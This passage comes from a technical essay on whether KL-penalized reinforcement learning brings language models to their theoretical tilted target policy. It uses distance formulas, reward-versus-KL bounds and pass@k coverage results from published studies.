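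KL(π_θ‖π*) = KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − p/β + log( 1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(1/β) ).

For β = 0.001, this distance is very nearly KL(π_θ‖π_ref) + 1000·(1 − p) + log p₀. If the reference gets a question right 10% of the time, and the policy gets it right 99% of the time and is 5 nats from the reference, then the policy is 5 + 10 − 2.3 = 12.7 nats from its target.

Developers can already collect the numbers needed to calculate the distance, provided they do so separately for each question. A thousand reference answers give log p₀ to within about 0.1 nats when p₀ is 10%. The policy's accuracy is harder to measure precisely enough, because a thousand answers leave a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is 3 nats at β = 0.001. If the reference never solves a question in a thousand attempts, the data give only an upper limit on log Z, and therefore on the distance. The forward KL can also be measured,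 since rejection sampling gives exact samples from the target whenever p₀ is not too small.

This shortcut doesn't work for learned reward models, because their scores are continuous and, at small β, a few unsampled answers may contribute almost all of Z.

### Tests that can refute arrival

Without log Z, one can still check whether a policy has the properties the target must have. The formula for pairs of answers, which *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) also derives, requires only the two models' probabilities and the rewards.

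The slope test takes a prompt from the training set and samples a few dozen answers from the reference and from the trained policy, at temperature 1 and without cutting off unlikely tokens. It then plots log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) for each complete answer against r(y). At the target, the points lie on a line with slope 1/β. If the developers replaced the reference during training and the test compares the policy with the original model, the slope should be the sum of 1/β over all the rounds. A slope that is too shallow suggests unfinished training, as in the Qwen experiment, or a penalty with the wrong form. A slope that flattens at low rewards suggests that the policy stopped sampling bad answers before it had suppressed them enough.

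The scatter gives a rough distance. Hold the slope at 1/β instead of fitting it, and compute

D(y) = log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β

for the policy's own answers. At the target, D is the same for every answer. If it is instead roughly normal with a standard deviation of s, then KL(π_θ‖π*) is about s²/2, so a spread of 2 nats means a distance of about 2 nats and a spread of 10 means about 50. The squared-error methods minimize this same scatter, so models trained with them need testing on fresh answers. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) discusses a variant that replaces log Z with the average reward. That substitution would spoil a measurement, because in the worked example it gives 0.44 instead of 2.20.

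The ratio test compares answers with equal rewards, which should have the same log-ratio. It also works on groups of answers. Suppose the reference uses algebra in 80% of its correct solutions to a problem, and the trained policy uses it in 95%. With 200 correct solutions from each model, the difference is almost five standard errors, so the policy has not reached the target for any β. Any such test needs some answers sampled from the reference, because a sample from the trained policy will not contain answers that the policy no longer produces.

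When β is very small, a single wrong answer can show that a trained policy has not reached its target. Suppose β = 0.001, the reward is binary, and the reference gets a question right 10% of the time. The target then gives all wrong answers together a probability of about 10^−433.

Small numerical errors can look like scatter in these tests. In the Qwen experiment, merging one checkpoint's trained adapter into the main weights changed the measured entropy of its choices from 0.976 to 1.030 nats. A consistent error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens.

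A policy can pass the slope and ratio tests and still be far from the target, because the tests don't cover answers that were never sampled. A squared-error loss can be at its minimum for a wrong policy for the same reason. Only the intercept, which should be −log Z, would reveal the error. With a binary reward, one can check the intercept because p₀ determines log Z. With a learned reward, the check requires knowing log Z, which the tests were meant to avoid.

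## Indirect evidence from larger training runs

Developers of large models rarely publish enough to estimate how far a trained policy is from the tilted target, but they do publish rewards, KL divergences and success rates over many attempts. These figures can rule out that a policy reached the target, but they can't confirm it.

### Reward plotted against KL

Because a tilted target has the highest expected reward of any policy at its KL from the reference, plotting reward against KL for every β gives a curve that no policy can rise above. A policy below the curve is not the target for any β, and the size of the gap has an exact meaning. If π_β is the tilted target with the same expected reward as a policy π, the terms in r/β and log Z cancel and leave

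KL(π‖π_β) = KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_β‖π_ref).

The horizontal distance from the policy to the curve is thus the policy's KL divergence from the nearest tilted target, in nats. The same holds for averages over many prompts if all the prompts share one β.

For a binary reward the curve needs no estimate of Z. Write p₀ for the reference's accuracy on a question and p for the policy's. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is the sum of

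- p·log(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)), which is all that a tilted target with accuracy p would need;
- p times the KL among correct answers, plus (1 − p) times the KL among wrong ones, which is the excess.

Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% requires a KL divergence of only 1.76 nats from the reference. A policy that made this gain and ended 5 nats from the reference is therefore 3.24 nats from the nearest tilted target.

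Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noticed that the reward in their PPO runs rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. They guessed that this line might be an upper bound. If the reference's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the bound is a gain of σ·√(2·KL), which is a straight line when plotted against √KL. But a straight training curve is weak evidence that a run follows the bound. As Bai and colleagues explain, small changes to a policy alter the reward in proportion to their size and the KL in proportion to the square of their size, so almost any path away from the reference starts out straight. A test of the bound would have to compare the slope with √2·σ.

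At the maximum of J, one more nat of KL raises the reward by exactly β, which gives another test of Bai and colleagues' runs. They used β = 0.001, and the KL was typically under 100. If reward grows with the square root of KL and a run ends at 100 nats, the last nat adds 0.001 only if the total gain in reward is 0.2. On the preference model's scale, a gain of 0.2 means the trained model's answer beats the original's 55% of the time. A gain that small would hardly have been worth reporting, so the runs almost certainly stopped well short of the maximum. Bai and colleagues also thought the KL penalty might be unnecessary.

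Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained GPT-3 models against a learned "proxy" reward, with a larger "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve a given amount of optimization. The tilted target has the lowest KL of any policy with the same proxy reward, so best-of-n's KL is at least that high. If PPO needed 30 nats for a proxy reward that best-of-n reached at 6, the PPO policy would be at least 24 nats from every tilted target. Most of these runs had no KL penalty, but the argument covers every β. Gao and colleagues plausibly suggest that the excess arises because some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward.

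In the penalized runs described earlier, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but only matched early stopping on the gold reward. Of the two rewards, J includes only the proxy, so these policies came closer to the bound.

Few later measurements help show whether trained models reach the optimum. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning and fits it to DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a fit that is quadratic in KL. But it plots win rates judged by GPT-4, not the reward that defines the optimum. Tang and Munos's more recent curves for an 8-billion-parameter Llama compare penalties with one another, not with the bound.

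*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts a 2023 finding by Kirk and colleagues that RLHF leaves models' output less diverse than supervised fine-tuning does. This loss of diversity does not by itself show that training missed the optimum, because with a learned reward the optimum is usually less diverse than the reference model.

### What the target implies for pass@k

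Binary rewards allow a sharper test. The tilted target multiplies the probability of every correct answer by

exp(1/β)/Z = 1 / ( p₀ + (1 − p₀)·exp(−1/β) ),

which is at least 1, because the denominator is a weighted average of 1 and a smaller number. Accuracy on the question therefore cannot fall. Since pass@k for one question is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, it cannot fall at any k either. If a trained model's average pass@k is below the reference's, the model has missed the target on at least one question.

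A fall in pass@k on training questions rules out several possible targets. Every β gives a factor of at least 1, so pass@k would not fall in a run that stopped partway along the tilted path. It also would not fall under the optimum for a forward-KL penalty or under GRPO's stationary policy. Even with no penalty, an optimal policy would answer every training question correctly.

Large values of k make the test sensitive to hard questions. If accuracy on one question drops from 1% to 0.1%, the average reward on it drops by only 0.009, but pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%.

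Collapse among the correct answers to a single question does not lower pass@k. If a model starts with two correct answers at 8% and 2%, and ends up giving the first one 90% of the time, its pass@k rises at every k. Dymetman attributes falls below the base model to the representation gap, but his collapsed policy is right 99.6% of the time, so its pass@k is above the reference's. Coverage can fall only if different questions compete for the same parameters.

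Suppose 90% of questions can be solved only by method A and the other 10% only by method B, and the base model picks each method half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If the network can't distinguish the two kinds of question, maximizing reward makes it always use method A, so pass@1 rises to 90% and pass@10 falls to 90%. The tilted target would use the right method for each question.

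### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

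Most of these results come from test questions, and training pushes the policy toward the target only on the questions it trains on. On a test question, a fall may reflect poor generalization from a policy that did reach its target in training. The most relevant numbers are therefore those for the 2,000 Omni-MATH questions on which Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO:

| GRPO steps | Training questions, pass@1 | Training questions, pass@256 | Held-out questions, pass@1 | Held-out questions, pass@256 |
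|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training questions, pass@256 fell by 2.9 points, a net loss of 58 solved questions. If a fifth of the questions have about an even chance of being solved in 256 attempts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

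The decline depends on how long training lasts. In a comparison of six algorithms, with GRPO measured at step 150, REINFORCE++ finished slightly above the base model on both the training and the held-out questions. All six were above it on another benchmark, MATH500. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also examines the link between the decline and excessive training.

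### What weakens the inference

These runs had no KL penalty, so there was no tilted target to reach. The fall still shows that training left the tilted path, which exact natural-gradient steps would have followed. Yue and colleagues also trained with a penalty of β = 0.001, and that run had similar pass@1 but much lower pass@128 than training without the penalty. At that β, both the target and the forward-KL optimum are almost always right on any question that the base model can solve even once in a billion attempts. Accuracy alone therefore suggests that the penalized run was far from both. It was a single run, though, and other experiments found that a penalty helps coverage. In theorem-proving tests by Kruszewski and colleagues, GRPO with β = 0.1 kept pass@256 at the base model's level.

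A more technical problem is that the guarantee applies to the models' own probabilities, but Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least likely 5% of tokens at each step. A lower temperature favours answers with one likely wording over correct answers that can be worded in many ways. In principle, a policy exactly at its target could then score below the reference. Yue and colleagues partly addressed this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but still fell behind the base model at large k.

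The target also depends on the verifier, which determines the reward in training. If the training verifier rejects a correct answer for its format, the target makes that answer less likely, and a more lenient test would show a loss of coverage. Length limits can have the same effect. The training runs cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, whereas the main evaluations allowed 16,384.

Given enough attempts, a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, which would overstate what it can solve. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's advantage on GSM8K. The same pattern appeared in code, where passing a full set of unit tests by luck is very unlikely.

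### Is the base model a ceiling?

Yue and colleagues conclude more broadly that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. They treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper limit and find that the pass@1 of all six algorithms is 43 to 44 points below it on the held-out questions.

The exact optimum has no such ceiling, since it can favour even answers that the base model almost never gives. The practical limit comes from sampling. With eight answers per question, as in these runs, a question with a 1% success rate yields no correct answer 92% of the time. That question then gives GRPO no signal, while updates from easier questions keep changing the shared parameters. Raising the number of answers to 32 improved pass@128, which fits this explanation. But that run stopped after 220 steps, before it had converged, and this could also explain the improvement, since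 shorter training preserves coverage.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model past the ceiling set by its base model. That result would be compatible with the tilted target, but it would not show that training had reached it, because many other policies also have a higher pass@k than the reference.

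Yue and colleagues also report that the base model assigns quite high probability to the trained model's answers, which they take as a sign that no new reasoning has appeared. They compared these answers with all of the base model's answers to two AIME problems. A test of convergence should compare only the two models' correct answers, which would have the same distribution at the target. If the trained model's correct answers were typically more probable under the base model than the base model's own, training would have favoured the likelier solutions more than tilting allows.

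### Changing the divergence

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame the reverse-KL penalty for much of the lost coverage and propose replacing it with the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They split the training questions by how often the original model answers them correctly. They use ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty on the hard questions, and replace the reward on the easy ones with a divergence loss computed on correct answers from the original model.

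Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries on questions from the Bird dataset, and tested on other Bird questions and on Spider, a different dataset. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The α-divergences used here are close to the reverse KL when α is near 0 and close to the forward KL when α is near 1.

| Training | Bird, single greedy answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
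|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% |
| DAPO settings with a reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Split, α = 0.2 | 60.1% | 69.1% | 80.1% |
| Split, α = 0.8 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 83.6% |
| Split, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% |
| Split, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon, all questions in both groups | 57.4% | 76.6% | 90.3% |

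Comparing the second and third rows of results comes close to testing the penalty alone, and the penalty improved coverage on both datasets without lowering greedy accuracy. This contradicts the claim that a reverse-KL penalty speeds up the loss of coverage. Results on mathematics questions, which were far from the training data, are more consistent with the claim. Average coverage over several values of k was 60.4% for the original model, 52.6% after DAPO and 48.5% with the penalty.

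The label "reverse KL" may be wrong. Li and colleagues describe their penalty as the standard GRPO implementation. That implementation normally puts the K3 estimator in the loss, which penalizes a token-level forward KL on text sampled from the trained policy. Li and colleagues may therefore have compared two forward-KL penalties computed on different texts.

The rows for α = 0.2, α = 0.8 and the forward KL come closer to changing only the divergence, since they share the split and the penalty weight. Pass@16 is 2.5 points higher on Bird and 5.6 higher on Spider with the forward KL than with α = 0.2. But changing which questions get the divergence loss has an effect at least as large. Putting every question in both groups raises the Jensen–Shannon model's pass@16 by 4.2 points on Bird and 6.2 on Spider, but lowers its greedy accuracy by 5.4 points. The resulting model is the only one in the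 table that beats the original on Bird at k = 16. The forward-KL loss is also equivalent to maximum likelihood on correct samples, so for easy questions the method amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Training does not reduce coverage, measured by pass@k, on every model and benchmark. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, every method raised average pass@k above the base model's 65.4%, with GRPO reaching 67.7% and the Jensen–Shannon version 70.7%. Coverage fell on AIME, but GRPO's 6.7-point drop there amounts to only two of the 30 problems. In a 32-billion-parameter database model, GRPO reduced pass@16 on Bird by just one point.

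Li and colleagues ran another experiment relevant to the equal-rewards property. They built a model that wrote queries in five styles and trained it with GRPO and their reverse-KL penalty. After training, most of its answers used a single style. In the filtered distribution, each style's share equals its share of the original model's correct answers, so one style should dominate only if the other four are almost always wrong. If they were not, the trained model did not reach the filtered distribution.

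### Penalizing only the excess

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a conditional KL, which is the divergence between the trained policy and the reference among correct answers only. In the decomposition of KL given earlier, this keeps the part that measures distortion among correct answers and drops the part that penalizes becoming more accurate.

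The conditional KL is zero at the tilted target for every β, because the target preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers. If the conditional KL is used as the penalty, the filtered distribution is the unique optimum at every positive penalty weight, because it is the only policy that is always right and has zero conditional KL. With the ordinary KL penalty, the optimum approaches the filtered distribution only as β goes to zero.

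Huang and colleagues apply the penalty only to correct answers. They estimate it by taking each correct answer's log-ratio to the reference and subtracting the average over the correct answers in the group. They prove that with n correct answers in a group of G, the expected gradient is (n − 1)/G times the true one, and zero if n is 0 or 1. The penalty is therefore weak on hard questions. In groups of four, the size they used, its average strength is 0.014 of the nominal value at 10% accuracy and 0.65 at 90%. In the tabular examples of plain gradient ascent, most of the distortion builds up while the policy is still often wrong, when this penalty has little effect.

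As with RAFT, falling entropy alone is weak evidence of collapse, because Huang and colleagues find that wrong answers are usually more varied than correct ones. If the entropy is 300 nats among wrong answers and 100 among correct ones, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% lowers the total from about 280 nats to 120, even if the correct answers keep their original proportions relative to one another.

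They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH dataset with GRPO. A conditional penalty of weight 1 preserved about as much entropy among correct answers as an ordinary KL penalty of weight 0.3, and gave higher accuracy. After 20 epochs, the model without a penalty did best on questions similar to its training data, but its pass@k collapsed on Apex 2025, a set of much harder competition problems. The conditional penalty gave better pass@k than the ordinary one. These results come from one small model and one random seed, and were measured on test questions. The entropy among correct answers can also stay the same while probability shifts between them, so the conditional KL on the training questions would measure more directly how closely the policy kept the target's proportions.
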